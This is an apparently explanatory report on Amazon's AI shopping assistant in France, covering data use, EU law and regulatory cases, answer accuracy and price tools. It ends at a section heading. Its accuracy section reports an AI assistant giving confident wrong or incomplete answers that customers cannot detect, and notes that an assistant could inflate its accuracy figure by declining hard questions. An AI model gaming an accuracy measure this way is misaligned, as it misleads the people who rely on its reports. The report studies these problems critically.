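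Amazon's European companies use personal information to choose ads that match what a customer seems to like. According to the American FAQs, someone who asks Alexa for paper towels or recipe ideas might get ads for cleaning products or cooking utensils. Customers can opt out of these interest-based ads, but they will still see other ads and may still get personalised recommendations. The opt-out on Alexa also doesn't cover ads that Amazon shows in its other apps, such as Amazon Music, even if the customer controls those apps through Alexa.

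In its British notice, Amazon says it is not in the business of selling customers' personal information. It says it doesn't share names, specific purchases or searches with ad companies, although it may share an advertising identifier, a code that represents a browser or device. In a privacy statement for India, Amazon also says it serves ads using only information that doesn't directly identify the customer. Such ads can still closely reflect a person's habits.

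It is unclear whether Amazon uses the account memory to choose ads. The stated purposes are broad enough to allow it, but Amazon's description of About You mentions only shopping recommendations. In June 2026, Amazon introduced the merged assistant to advertisers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). This shows that Amazon considers the assistant relevant to advertisers, but not that a pet food company can direct an ad at customers whose account memory includes a cat.

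### Amazon's case for personalisation

Amazon argues that it needs to understand customers' preferences to make good recommendations, and that shopping history is especially useful because it comes directly from people's choices. The argument has some merit, since a customer who has told Alexa which dishwasher they own doesn't want to look up the brand again when it breaks down. Amazon has also recommended products for years, so the basic practice won't surprise many customers.

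The argument is weaker for inferences, because customers choose what they buy but not what Amazon concludes from it. Customers can see and correct these conclusions on the About You page, which partly addresses the concern, but only if they find the page and only after Amazon has drawn the conclusions. The page is less reassuring for French customers because Amazon hasn't confirmed that they have the same one.

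Amazon also advises people not to share sensitive personal data or other information with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it. This advice appears in the American terms and on the American help page for Alexa for Shopping, but not in the British terms of 2025.

This is sound practical advice, because someone who never mentions an illness to Alexa leaves no transcript about it. But it covers only what a person says or types to Alexa, not a pregnancy test in the order history, a search for a blood pressure monitor, or a remark by another member of the household. It also conflicts with Amazon's promotion of the assistant, which invites American customers to keep details of their family and dietary needs up to date. A parent looking for snacks for a child with a nut allergy could leave out the allergy, but would then have to check the ingredients without the assistant's help.

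## What European law requires and how regulators have treated Amazon

EU lawmakers wrote none of the rules that apply to Alexa pour vos Achats with a shopping assistant in mind, so a hypothetical case helps show how they apply. A woman in Lille who has Alexa+ tells the Echo in her kitchen that she has taken up running and that her knees hurt. A week later she asks the assistant on Amazon.fr for running shoes, and it shows heavily cushioned pairs first. The French assistant does use conversations with Alexa to tailor its suggestions.

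| Law | What it covers at Amazon | What it demands in this case | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Every service that handles customers' personal data | A legal ground for reusing the remark, and ways to see it, delete it and object | Luxembourg's data authority, with those of other EU countries |
| French cookie rules | Anything that stores or reads information on a device in France | Consent, unless the service she asked for needs the information | The CNIL, France's data authority |
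| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | The marketplace and the advertising business, and other data Amazon combines with theirs | Consent before Amazon combines Alexa data with marketplace data | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | The Amazon store, including Amazon.fr | An option to get suggestions without profiling | European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that converse with people | Telling her that she is dealing with an AI | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office |

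The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the duty in the table. A companion proposal from November 2025, which doesn't appear to have become law, would amend the GDPR and move much of the cookie law into it.

### The remark under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. Answering the woman when she speaks to her Echo is part of the service she signed up for, so her contract with Amazon covers it. Keeping the remark and using it a week later to choose shoes is a different purpose. It isn't clear which ground Amazon relies on for that. The realistic candidates are the contract, Amazon's legitimate interests and the woman's consent.

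Amazon could argue that a personal shopping assistant needs personal details to work, so the contract covers this use too. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a company can rely on the contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalised content on a social network met that test. Amazon's argument would be somewhat stronger than Meta's, because people open the assistant to get advice. But Amazon sold running shoes for years without knowing about customers' knees, which suggests that such details may not be indispensable.

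To rely on legitimate interests, Amazon would need a lawful aim that it couldn't achieve as well in a less intrusive way, and the customer's rights must not outweigh that aim. The woman could then object, and Amazon would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, Amazon must always stop when she objects, and must end the related profiling too. It's debatable whether an answer to her own question counts as marketing, but an unrequested notification about running shoes would be easier to classify that way.

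Consent must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. It must also come from the person concerned, so an account holder who accepted Amazon's terms for everyone who uses the Echo could not consent for a visiting friend who mentioned sore knees.

Whichever ground applies, using the remark to choose shoes is almost certainly profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health, interests and personal preferences. The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) quotes this definition in full. The conclusions on Amazon's American About You page would easily fit it. Profiling is legal in the EU, but it brings these duties.

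The remark's mention of running is ordinary personal data, but its mention of sore knees is probably health data, which a company generally can't use without explicit consent. Purchases can reveal health too. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon's marketplace, the Court of Justice held that the order details were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. The ruling was about medicines, so it doesn't settle whether an order for a knee support or a pregnancy test is health data. But Amazon would take a considerable legal risk by letting the assistant draw conclusions from such orders without asking the customer.

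The woman can also ask Amazon for a copy of her data, and Amazon normally has a month to reply. The copy should include both the transcript and what Amazon has inferred about her. It can help her identify data to have erased, because Amazon may keep some records after customers delete their conversations. If she withdraws her consent and asks for erasure, Amazon needs another legal ground to keep a note that she has bad knees. It can keep the invoice for the shoes because tax and accounting law requires it.

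CNIL's *Achats et publicité*, a guide for French shoppers, links to advice on each of these rights and on the right to have a person review an automated decision. The right to human review is unlikely to help with a suggestion of running shoes, because it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit.

### Why Luxembourg leads and France can still act

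Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment. For Amazon this is Luxembourg's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD), which PPC Land (2026) identifies as the lead authority for Amazon Europe Core, the group's company in Luxembourg. If the woman in Lille complained to the CNIL about her Echo, the CNIL would pass the complaint to the CNPD. The CNPD would then draft a decision, and the CNIL could object to the draft.

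The CNIL can act alone when a French Amazon company is responsible for the data. In a case that did not involve customer data, it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million for the way the company monitored warehouse staff. Amazon called the findings factually wrong and said such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety and efficiency. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025, according to PPC Land.

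Cookies come under a separate law, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which each country writes into its own legislation. The GDPR's lead-authority system doesn't apply to it, so the CNIL can directly fine a Luxembourg company for what it stores or reads on devices in France. If the EU moved these rules into the GDPR, as the Commission proposed, Luxembourg's regulator would probably take the lead on much of their enforcement too.

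### Luxembourg's €746 million fine

The largest case against Amazon began in France. Decision Marketing's *Court shoots down €746m ‘flawed’ Amazon GDPR fine* traces it to a complaint that 10,000 people made in May 2018 through La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. They alleged that Amazon's personalised advertising didn't rest on free consent. The CNPD opened an investigation in April 2019. On July 15, 2021 it fined Amazon Europe Core €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay.

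At the time, Amazon relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using customers' data to choose ads. A company spokesperson told Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business publication, that the GDPR was ambiguous and came without clear guidance on advertising. The spokesperson said Amazon had worked in good faith to let customers control whether they saw personalised ads, and called the fine disproportionate.

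The Administrative Tribunal rejected Amazon's first appeal on March 18, 2025 (CNPD, 2025). Amazon then appealed to the higher Administrative Court, which annulled the original decision on March 12, 2026, although it agreed with the regulator on most of the breaches.

The judges found that Amazon had no valid legal ground for the advertising, mainly because it failed the necessity test. Amazon had argued that it could ask for consent, but that this wasn't an equal alternative because it would only get data from people who agreed. But by the hearing in January 2026, Amazon had switched to consent, and it didn't argue that its advertising had become less effective. The court took this as evidence that the earlier method had never been necessary. Amazon had also told customers too little and had not fully respected their rights to see, correct and erase their data.

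Paperjam lists a breach of the right to object among those the judgment confirmed, but PPC Land reports that the judges excluded it because the CNPD had first raised it as a separate charge in its final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond. PPC Land's account is probably more reliable because it gives the procedural history in detail.

The Luxembourg judges overturned the fine for two other reasons. In December 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had accepted in 2021 that Amazon hadn't acted intentionally, but it had never examined negligence. The ruling applied even though it came two years after the fine, because the Court of Justice was interpreting what the GDPR had meant from the start. The Luxembourg judges also found that the CNPD had treated a fine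 as the automatic result of a breach, without considering whether a reprimand or an order would have been enough.

Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the company. CNPD (2026) said the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety". Both descriptions are fair, because Amazon no longer owes the fine but the court confirmed that the company broke the law.

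On August 27, 2026, CNPD president Tine Larsen confirmed that the regulator was preparing a new decision in the case with the EU's other data authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). The CNPD still has to establish whether Amazon was at least negligent and which measures would be proportionate. Larsen said it was too early to give a date or predict the result.

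The judgment covers advertising, so it doesn't make the assistant's suggestions illegal. Its reasoning would still cause difficulties if Amazon relied on legitimate interests to reuse the remark about running. Amazon could ask customers whether the store may use what they tell Alexa, which makes it harder to argue that using it without asking is necessary. Amazon's best reply would be that the woman asked for advice about shoes, whereas nobody asks for an ad. That might affect how a court weighed her interests against the company's, but Amazon would still have to show that the reuse was necessary.

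### The CNIL's cookie decisions

The CNIL fined Amazon Europe Core €35 million in December 2020 over cookies on Amazon.fr, and imposed fines of €100 million on Google at the same time. Wery (2020), in *Cookies : 100.000.000 € d’amende contre Google*, summarises the case against Google as cookies without consent and unclear information, and describes the grounds against Amazon as largely similar.

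Amazon.fr had placed advertising cookies on visitors' computers as soon as they opened a page. A banner said that by using the site, they accepted cookies. It didn't explain that many of the cookies were used to personalise ads, or that people could refuse them. Visitors who arrived through an ad on another website received no information about the cookies.

Amazon disagreed with the decision and said it continually updated its privacy practices to comply with the law. On appeal, it argued that the CNIL had no jurisdiction over a Luxembourg company and that the fine was too high. The Conseil d'État rejected the appeal in June 2022, which ended the case in the French courts.

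A more recent decision against a French retailer is closer to what the assistant does. In October 2026 the CNIL fined two companies in the Fnac Darty group a total of €7 million. According to the CNIL's *Cookies et application mobile*, the case came from a complaint by the privacy group noyb, and the CNIL inspected the Fnac app in March 2024. Rijo (2026) reports in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* that the app had about 37,400 users a day and kept sending data after users refused consent. Fnac had a month to comply or face a penalty of €10,000 a day.

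Trackers used for product recommendations need consent, so a retailer can't avoid asking for it by describing its tracking as help with shopping instead of advertising. Amazon can still personalise suggestions from orders stored on its own servers, because the cookie rules cover only what a company stores on a customer's device or reads from it.

An Echo is such a device. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data authorities, advised that a company doesn't need consent to access information on a speaker when carrying out a user's request, but does need it for other purposes, such as building a profile of the user. On that reading, Amazon can process the sentence about sore knees so that Alexa can reply, but needs the woman's consent before collecting it for her shopping profile. The guidelines aren't binding on courts,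 but the CNIL helped to write them and would probably follow them.

### Combining Alexa data with the marketplace

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is stricter than the GDPR on this point, but it applies only to gatekeepers, which are very large platform companies that the European Commission has designated. In September 2023 the Commission designated Amazon for two services, its marketplace and its advertising business. The DMA allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants too, but the 2023 decision didn't include Alexa.

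Article 5(2) still applies to Alexa when Amazon uses Alexa's data in the store. It bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or using one service's data in the other, unless it has offered the customer a specific choice and the customer has consented. If the customer refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. It also can't rely on its contract or its legitimate interests instead of consent, though the GDPR might allow this.

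Amazon collected the woman's remark through Alexa, and the assistant used it to rank products in the marketplace. This looks like the kind of transfer the article covers, so Amazon should need her consent. It wouldn't need consent under this article to suggest shoes based on her earlier marketplace orders, because that data stays within one service.

Amazon might answer that Alexa pour vos Achats is a single product, and that nothing moves between services when a customer uses it. That argument would be somewhat convincing for a conversation typed on Amazon.fr, but less so for a remark made to a speaker in a kitchen, because Alexa+ has its own terms and access requirements and customers can use it without shopping.

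In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) because people who refused to let the company combine their data had to pay for Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that the decision forced it to offer a worse service. The Commission said people who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative. For the woman in Lille, that would mean an assistant that still compares shoes and tracks their prices but doesn't use anything she says at home. It isn't clear whether Amazon asks French customers for this consent, and the Commission doesn't appear to have taken a decision against Amazon under Article 5(2).

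### Suggestions without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to give users at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, the software that suggests or ranks information. The Commission designated the Amazon store as such a platform on April 25, 2023, because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The designation covers goods sold by Amazon and by other sellers, and Amazon.fr is among the websites the judgment lists.

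Amazon didn't dispute the number of users, but it asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation, or at least to exempt it from Article 38 and the duty to publish a register of its ads. It argued that shops don't pose the society-wide risks the law is meant to reduce. eucrim's *GC* reports Amazon's view that lawmakers designed the rules for businesses that make their money from advertising and spreading content, while its store simply enables the sale of goods.

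Amazon said Article 38 would make it harder for customers to find products that interested them. It also argued that profiling helps small companies with specialised products, and that without it the store would have to promote better-known brands.

The General Court dismissed the case on November 19, 2025. It held that marketplaces can spread illegal products to a large part of the population and affect consumer protection. The judges reasoned that Article 38 couldn't harm customers, because anyone who disliked the unprofiled suggestions could switch back. They added that Amazon hadn't explained why people couldn't find specialised products by searching with criteria. They accepted that the rule limits Amazon's freedom to present products as it likes, but held that consumer protection justified the limit, according to CJEU's *DSA* (2025), the court's press summary.

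The judges gave lawmakers wide discretion and asked only whether the rules were manifestly inappropriate. So the ruling is good evidence that Article 38 is lawful, but much weaker evidence that shoppers do better without profiling.

Both sides have appealed. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal on February 2. The Commission won the case but objects that the judges let Amazon challenge some provisions at all, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). Amazon has to comply in the meantime. In March 2024, the Court of Justice rejected Amazon's request for a suspension, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

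The assistant selects and ranks products, so it appears to be a recommender system itself. If so, a setting that covers only the rows of suggestions on the home page isn't enough. The woman should be able to ask for running shoes and get an answer that doesn't draw on the kitchen remark or her past orders. She could still mention her knees in the question if she wanted cushioned shoes. The DSA also requires the platform to make this choice easy to reach from where the suggestions appear, and to explain in its terms the main factors that determine the suggestions.

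An assistant that is always present would comply with Article 38 if it could work without a profile, because the article doesn't oblige Amazon to let people switch the assistant off. It isn't clear whether the French version can work this way. Article 38 is also less certain to apply when Alexa recommends a product aloud through an Echo, because the Commission designated the store and not the speaker.

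### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design conversational AI systems so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Amazon should find this requirement easy to meet, because it presents Alexa pour vos Achats as an AI assistant and most customers who tap the Alexa icon won't expect a human to reply.

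The notice doesn't have to mention the data behind an answer. The woman could know that software had chosen her shoes without knowing that her remark in the kitchen had influenced the choice. To find that out, she depends on the GDPR's duties to tell people how a company uses their data and on the DSA's duty to explain recommendations.

### No public case about the assistant

No complaint, inquiry or regulator's statement about Alexa pour vos Achats itself appears to be public as of early December 2026. The service opened only in mid-November, and regulators may have raised questions with Amazon privately, so the lack of public action is weak evidence that the service complies. Amazon told Paperjam that it works with regulators to ensure that new services are "fully understood and legally compliant", but it was responding to the advertising judgment and didn't mention the assistant.

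A customer can ask Amazon which legal ground it uses for her conversations and request a copy of what it has inferred from them, without waiting for an inquiry. If the reply is unsatisfactory, she can complain to the CNIL. A GDPR complaint would then go to Luxembourg, where the 2018 complaint still has no final decision on a penalty.

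## How accurate the answers are

On November 13, 2026, the day Amazon launched Alexa pour vos Achats in France, Reuters reported on an internal Amazon document about the company's product data. In Reuters' summary of the document, which The Jerusalem Post ran under the title *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, Amazon's own AI shopping agent "often provides inaccurate information". Le Recul prints a fuller passage in French, presented as a quotation from the document. According to that passage, many of Rufus's answers are factually wrong or incomplete, and customers lack the expertise to notice.

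Amazon replied that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that a brainstorming document didn't necessarily reflect its current plans. It also told Reuters that its own data showed about 97% accuracy worldwide, according to Le Recul. InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026) gives the same figure, but both outlets were summarising Reuters, so they count as one source. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the measurement behind the figure.

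The document and the 97% figure could both be right. The document is about Rufus, so it may describe an older and worse assistant. "Often" is also vague for a product with so many users. More than 300 million people used Rufus in 2025. If each had asked one question and 3% of the answers had been wrong, Rufus would have given more than 9 million wrong answers.

### The plan behind the document

The document proposes the World Product Graph, a database of nearly every product for sale anywhere, including those Amazon doesn't stock. Some brands and retailers would send Amazon their product data continuously, and Amazon would use software to copy more from other retailers' websites. According to the document, Coca-Cola and Bayer had already agreed to contribute, and Amazon had met with Procter & Gamble about a trial.

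Amazon wants the database because shoppers leave its site to do their research. Reuters cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley report that found 16% of online shoppers began researching products on Amazon and 57% on Google. Among people who already knew exactly what they wanted, 41% started on Amazon and 23% on Google. An assistant that gives advice is most useful to people who are still deciding, and they are less likely to start on Amazon.

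A particular concern in the paper was "product relationships", which customers had to research on brand websites, review sites and technical forums. A typical question would be whether a certain capsule fits a certain coffee machine. The machine's maker knows, but a seller who lists capsules on Amazon may not have named every compatible model. If the assistant finds no answer in the catalogue, even a very capable language model has to guess or leave the question open.

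Better data could correct mistakes that a better model wouldn't, and it could also save money. Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), a summary of the Reuters article, mentions that the database might let the assistant use cheaper models. This is plausible because a small model can read a list of compatible machines, but it takes a more capable one to work out compatibility from scattered reviews.

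The document is a PR/FAQ, a memo that Amazon staff use to argue for a new product. Such memos typically run to six pages and combine a press release from the future, here dated October 1, 2027, with questions and answers. The authors had a good reason to stress the assistant's weaknesses, because poor answers strengthened the case for a database that would improve them. The project belongs to the unit that manages Amazon's catalogue, so the authors were probably criticising a product that other teams had built.

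On the other hand, the document was written for colleagues who could check its claims, and an invented defect would have weakened the proposal. It is good evidence that some people at Amazon considered wrong answers a serious problem. Neither Reuters nor Le Recul reports an error rate from it, so it is poor evidence of how common those answers were. Reuters couldn't establish whether Amazon will go ahead with the plan, although one of its sources said the company was already moving staff to the project.

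Amazon has been concerned about its product data since at least July 2025, when Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s secret Starfish project aims to become the world’s product source* (2025) summarised a Business Insider report on the Starfish project. AI models would combine information from outside websites and images to produce "complete, correct, and consistent product information globally". The models could also add mistakes to the catalogue, which the shopping assistant would then repeat.

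### What "97% accurate" could mean

The overall accuracy figure depends heavily on which questions Amazon counted. Suppose, for illustration, that four-fifths of them are easy, such as the wattage of a drill, and that the assistant gets 99.5% of those right. An overall accuracy of 97% would then mean that it gets only 87% of the harder questions right, or about one in eight wrong. Customers who mainly ask whether one product works with another could easily get wrong answers more often than average.

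The figure also depends on what counts as one answer. A buying guide may contain ten statements about details such as price, size and materials. If Amazon checked each statement separately and found 97% of them correct, about 74% of such guides would be free of errors.

The reliability of the accuracy check also depends on who or what did it. Amazon's employees could compare the answers with manufacturers' manuals, which would be reliable but slow. Another language model could check far more answers, though it might make some of the same mistakes as the first. Customers' thumb ratings would be the least reliable measure, especially if customers can't spot the errors, as is the case according to the internal document.

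Omissions may explain much of the disagreement. For example, a customer might ask whether a coffee machine takes Nespresso capsules, and the assistant might correctly reply that it does. But Nespresso sells two types, Original and Vertuo, and a machine made for one can't use the other. A checker who looks only for false statements would pass this answer, and the customer could still buy the wrong capsules. Complaints in the internal document covered incomplete answers as well as false ones, whereas Amazon's figure, as reported, is for accuracy. An assistant could raise its accuracy by declining to answer difficult questions.

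Even if 97% of answers are correct, a shopper who asks ten questions has about a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, assuming the errors are independent of each other. This is because the chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The table shows how the chance of a wrong answer changes with the number of questions and the accuracy.

| Questions asked | At least one wrong, if 99% accurate | If 97% accurate | If 90% accurate |
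|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% |

At 97%, a customer who asks 23 questions is slightly more likely than not to get at least one wrong answer.

In practice the errors won't be fully independent. If a seller has entered the wrong dimensions for a wardrobe, the assistant may get every question about its size wrong. The average is still 0.3 wrong answers per ten questions, but fewer customers get any wrong answers, and those who do get several. In the most extreme case, 3% of customers would get ten wrong answers out of ten and everyone else would get none. Errors that share a source are also harder to catch, because a customer who rephrases the question may get the same wrong figure from the same listing.

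### Which errors customers notice

On Amazon's forum for sellers, a meat seller who posts as Seller_4mcVCJvBL6iWQ described a one-star review from a customer who said that Rufus had lied about whether the beef was ground or sliced like steak. The seller was blamed for an answer they had no control over. The exchange appears to date from around the beginning of 2026, before Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+.

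Complaints tend to be about errors that customers can see, so they would undercount the rest. A customer who opens a packet of beef can see whether an answer about the cut was right, but may never find out that an answer about how long a battery will last, or whether a plastic is safe in the microwave, was wrong.

In the forum thread *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details*, another seller objects that Rufus brought up whether a decorative fridge magnet leaves residue when removed. Amazon doesn't ask for this detail when a seller lists a magnet, so the listing didn't cover it. The seller felt that mentioning residue implied a defect. If Rufus merely noted that the listing had no information about residue, the answer would probably pass an accuracy check, even though it might put off a buyer for no good reason. Sellers have a commercial interest in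 such disputes, and a few posts can't establish how often they arise.

Customers seem to mind when they learn of an error. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, describes a European study published in August in which researchers showed people incorrect advice from an AI shopping assistant. These participants felt much more strongly that the service had fallen short of their expectations. The results suggest that whether people keep using an assistant, or buy what it recommends, may depend more on their trust in it than on the error itself. If so, an error that nobody notices does little harm to the assistant's reputation, and Amazon can't treat continued use as proof that the answers are right.

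### Tests of recommendations

Most of the outside tests concern recommendations, so they can't confirm or refute Amazon's 97% figure. A recommendation depends on what the customer wants, and several products may suit them equally well, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a statement about a product's weight.

The most recent test of Amazon's assistant comes from SmartScout, a company that analyses Amazon's marketplace. On November 9, 2026, SmartScout asked the assistant about eight product categories and counted how many of the 24 best-selling brands it named. Le Recul reports that the assistant named 13, the same number as ChatGPT and more than Google's Gemini. Le Recul also credits the assistant with answering much as a product-testing site would, by explaining what to look for, comparing products and summarising reviews.

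The assistant scored 13 out of 24, or 54%, but the other 11 brands aren't errors. An assistant would lose points for recommending an excellent product from a little-known company and gain them for naming a famous brand, even if it misdescribed the product. Alexa tied with ChatGPT even though Amazon has detailed records of what sells in its own store, and simply recommending the most popular brands there should have beaten an outside chatbot. One brand more or fewer changes the score by four percentage points, so a repeat of the test could easily break the tie.

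An experiment outside Amazon shows how much a recommendation can depend on the model. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, had three versions of Anthropic's Claude choose 1,980 times from the same 20 products in the catalogue of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. The three models never agreed on the top product, so if one of the 20 really was the best, at least two models picked something else. Amazon's assistant also runs on several models, so two customers with similar needs could get different recommendations partly because different models handled their requests.

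Journalists have tried the assistant on everyday tasks, some of which are easier to mark than others. In Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa shop my kids' back-to-school supplies*, a parent had the three assistants shop for school supplies, and anyone can check the resulting baskets against the list. In *Can AI Find the Perfect Gift?*, Brennan (2026) asked four free assistants, including Alexa, for a present for someone who has everything, and considered both the ideas and the ease of checkout. That task has no list of correct answers. Each article reports one person's trial, so neither can establish an error rate.

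### Older tests and an audit of dialects

Criticism of Rufus from its first year is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Rufus began to answer questions with five specific products instead of links to search results. A customer could buy any of the five with two clicks. Marketplace Pulse wrote in *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* that these suggestions were often wrong. The change made mistakes more serious, because customers have to compare the products on a page of search results but may just buy one of the five that Rufus names.

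In December 2023, before Rufus existed, Bloomberg reported that Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews sometimes exaggerated complaints. If a handful of buyers out of thousands mention a smell, for example, a summary saying "some customers dislike the smell" would be true but would make the problem sound more common than it is. French customers now see AI summaries on product pages too, so this would be worth testing again.

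The merger with Alexa+ makes even recent tests of Rufus less useful. According to Hesse, Amazon says the German version draws on Alexa+'s knowledge as well as its personalisation. A test from early 2026 would therefore have covered only part of what customers use today.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) is still relevant because it concerns how people phrase their questions. It tested Rufus with questions in standard English and in other English dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to the dialect versions, and typing errors widened the gap. In African American English, for example, a speaker can leave out the verb "is" and ask "this jacket machine washable?". A person would easily understand the question, but a system trained mostly on standard English may not handle it as well.

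The researchers measured the quality of answers to English questions, so their results don't give a rate of factual errors or predict accuracy in France. The results do show that an average can hide differences between groups of customers. An assistant could be 97% accurate overall and noticeably worse for people who write in a regional dialect, make spelling mistakes or are still learning the language.

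### Answers in French

None of these tests gives an error rate for answers in French. Even Le Recul's favourable remarks about the advice are based on tests by others.

Amazon's 97% figure is a worldwide average, so it doesn't show how accurate the answers are in France. If French customers asked 5% of all questions and got correct answers only 80% of the time, the average would still be 97% as long as everyone else got correct answers about 98% of the time. There is no evidence that French answers are anywhere near that inaccurate, but the average can't rule it out. Amazon also gave the figure on the day the French service opened, so it can't include any meaningful record of how the new assistant performs in France. At most, it covers the older French version of Rufus.

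Answers in French could be worse than those in English. A product may have thousands of reviews in English and a few dozen in French, so the assistant has less to summarise or more to translate. A listing translated from English may give American sizes or describe a plug that doesn't fit French sockets. The models probably handle ordinary French very well, so problems are more likely to come from the product data than from the grammar.

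A useful test would ask the assistant the same factual questions in French and English, about products sold in both countries, and check the answers against the manufacturers' specifications. It would need to include questions about compatibility, count omissions separately, and be fairly large. If a tester asked 100 independent questions and found three wrong answers, the true error rate could plausibly range from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 wrong answers out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 2% to 4%.

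### What Amazon promises

In its American terms of use, Amazon doesn't guarantee that Alexa's content is accurate or complete. It warns that Alexa may "get things wrong", which includes taking a different action from the one the customer asked for, and it limits its liability to $50 unless the law requires otherwise. Le Recul reports that the French terms of October 2026 don't guarantee Alexa's accuracy either. Such disclaimers are common and are weak evidence of the error rate, since a company whose assistant was almost never wrong would probably include one too.

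French customers who buy the wrong thing because of a bad answer have some protection under consumer law. People who buy online in the EU can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although this right doesn't cover perishable food. A refund is enough for a box of the wrong capsules, but it doesn't undo an allergic reaction or repair an appliance damaged by the wrong part. For questions about allergens or compatible parts, it's worth checking the label or the manufacturer's instructions before ordering.

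## Whether the assistant finds the best price

Amazon's French advertising says the assistant helps customers find the right products "au meilleur prix" ("at the best price"). That could mean the lowest price on Amazon.fr at that moment, a low price compared with what Amazon has charged before, or the lowest price in any shop. A pair of headphones can be at its lowest Amazon price of the year while another shop sells it for €20 less, so a customer can get accurate advice about Amazon's prices and still overpay.

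| Meaning of "best price" | What the check requires | Can the French assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on Amazon.fr now | Current offers from Amazon and other sellers in its store | Yes, in principle |
| Low compared with Amazon's past prices | A record of earlier prices | Yes, for up to a year, if the product has a price history |
| Lowest in any shop | Current prices in other shops | Apparently not |

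Amazon has the data to compare offers on its own site, where it and several other sellers may sell the same headphones at different prices and with different delivery charges. But the assistant won't necessarily recommend the cheapest offer. Customers usually ask for something good at a reasonable price, a request many products could meet, and a sponsored suggestion may cost more than the product below it. Customers who care mainly about price can sort the search results by price and look at the other sellers' offers on the product page.

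According to Le Recul, the assistant doesn't compare Amazon with other retailers, so it can't do much to help shoppers find lower prices elsewhere. The proposed World Product Graph might eventually help, if Amazon builds it and includes up-to-date prices.

### Price history and alerts

According to Techopedia, Amazon introduced price history in 2024, and more than 50 million people had used it by the time Amazon extended it to cover a year. Langumier (2026) reported in *Amazon affiche enfin l’historique des prix* on August 24 that it had begun to appear on some products in France. French customers therefore had at least part of this function almost three months before Alexa pour vos Achats opened.

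Amazon now shows price history over 30, 90 and 365 days in nine countries, including France. Customers can click the price history link next to the price on a product page, or open the assistant there and ask about past prices.

The one-year view can help shoppers check whether a discount is real. According to Techopedia, many shoppers believe that some merchants raise a price just before a sale, then return to the usual price and call it a discount. Suppose a seller raises the price of a coffee machine from €60 to €80 in mid-August, then lowers it to €60 on Black Friday, November 27. The 90-day view begins on August 29, so it shows a steady €80 followed by an apparent discount. The one-year view also shows the earlier months when the machine cost €60.

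The answer also depends on how the customer asks. One of Amazon's suggested questions is "Is this the lowest price recently?", and the assistant could correctly answer yes if the price was lower in spring but not since. It's safer to ask for the lowest price of the past 365 days or to check the chart.

Even a full year of prices has limits. A product that came out in October has only a few weeks of history. When a manufacturer replaces a model, the new one may start with an empty chart, although the old model's price would be a useful guide. It is also unclear from Amazon's description whether the chart includes coupons, delivery charges or prices reserved for Prime members. Keepa, which Langumier compared with Amazon's tool, and camelcamelcamel are independent trackers that keep their own records of Amazon's prices. They are useful as a second source because Amazon has an interest in the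 sale.

Amazon says more than 100 million customers worldwide have used its price history tool in 2026. This is good evidence that people want the information, but it doesn't show that they paid less. Some will have seen a lower past price in the chart and waited. Others may have bought sooner because the chart reassured them, and Amazon promotes the tool partly as a way to feel confident about a deal.

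Price alerts are for customers who can wait, and the price history helps them choose a realistic target. If the headphones have cost between €55 and €100 over the year, an alert at €60 has a fair chance of going off, while one at €40 may never go off. The customer still decides whether to buy after receiving an alert, unlike with Auto Buy in the United States. An alert for Amazon's price won't help if another shop lowers its price to €60 first.

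### The 30-day rule

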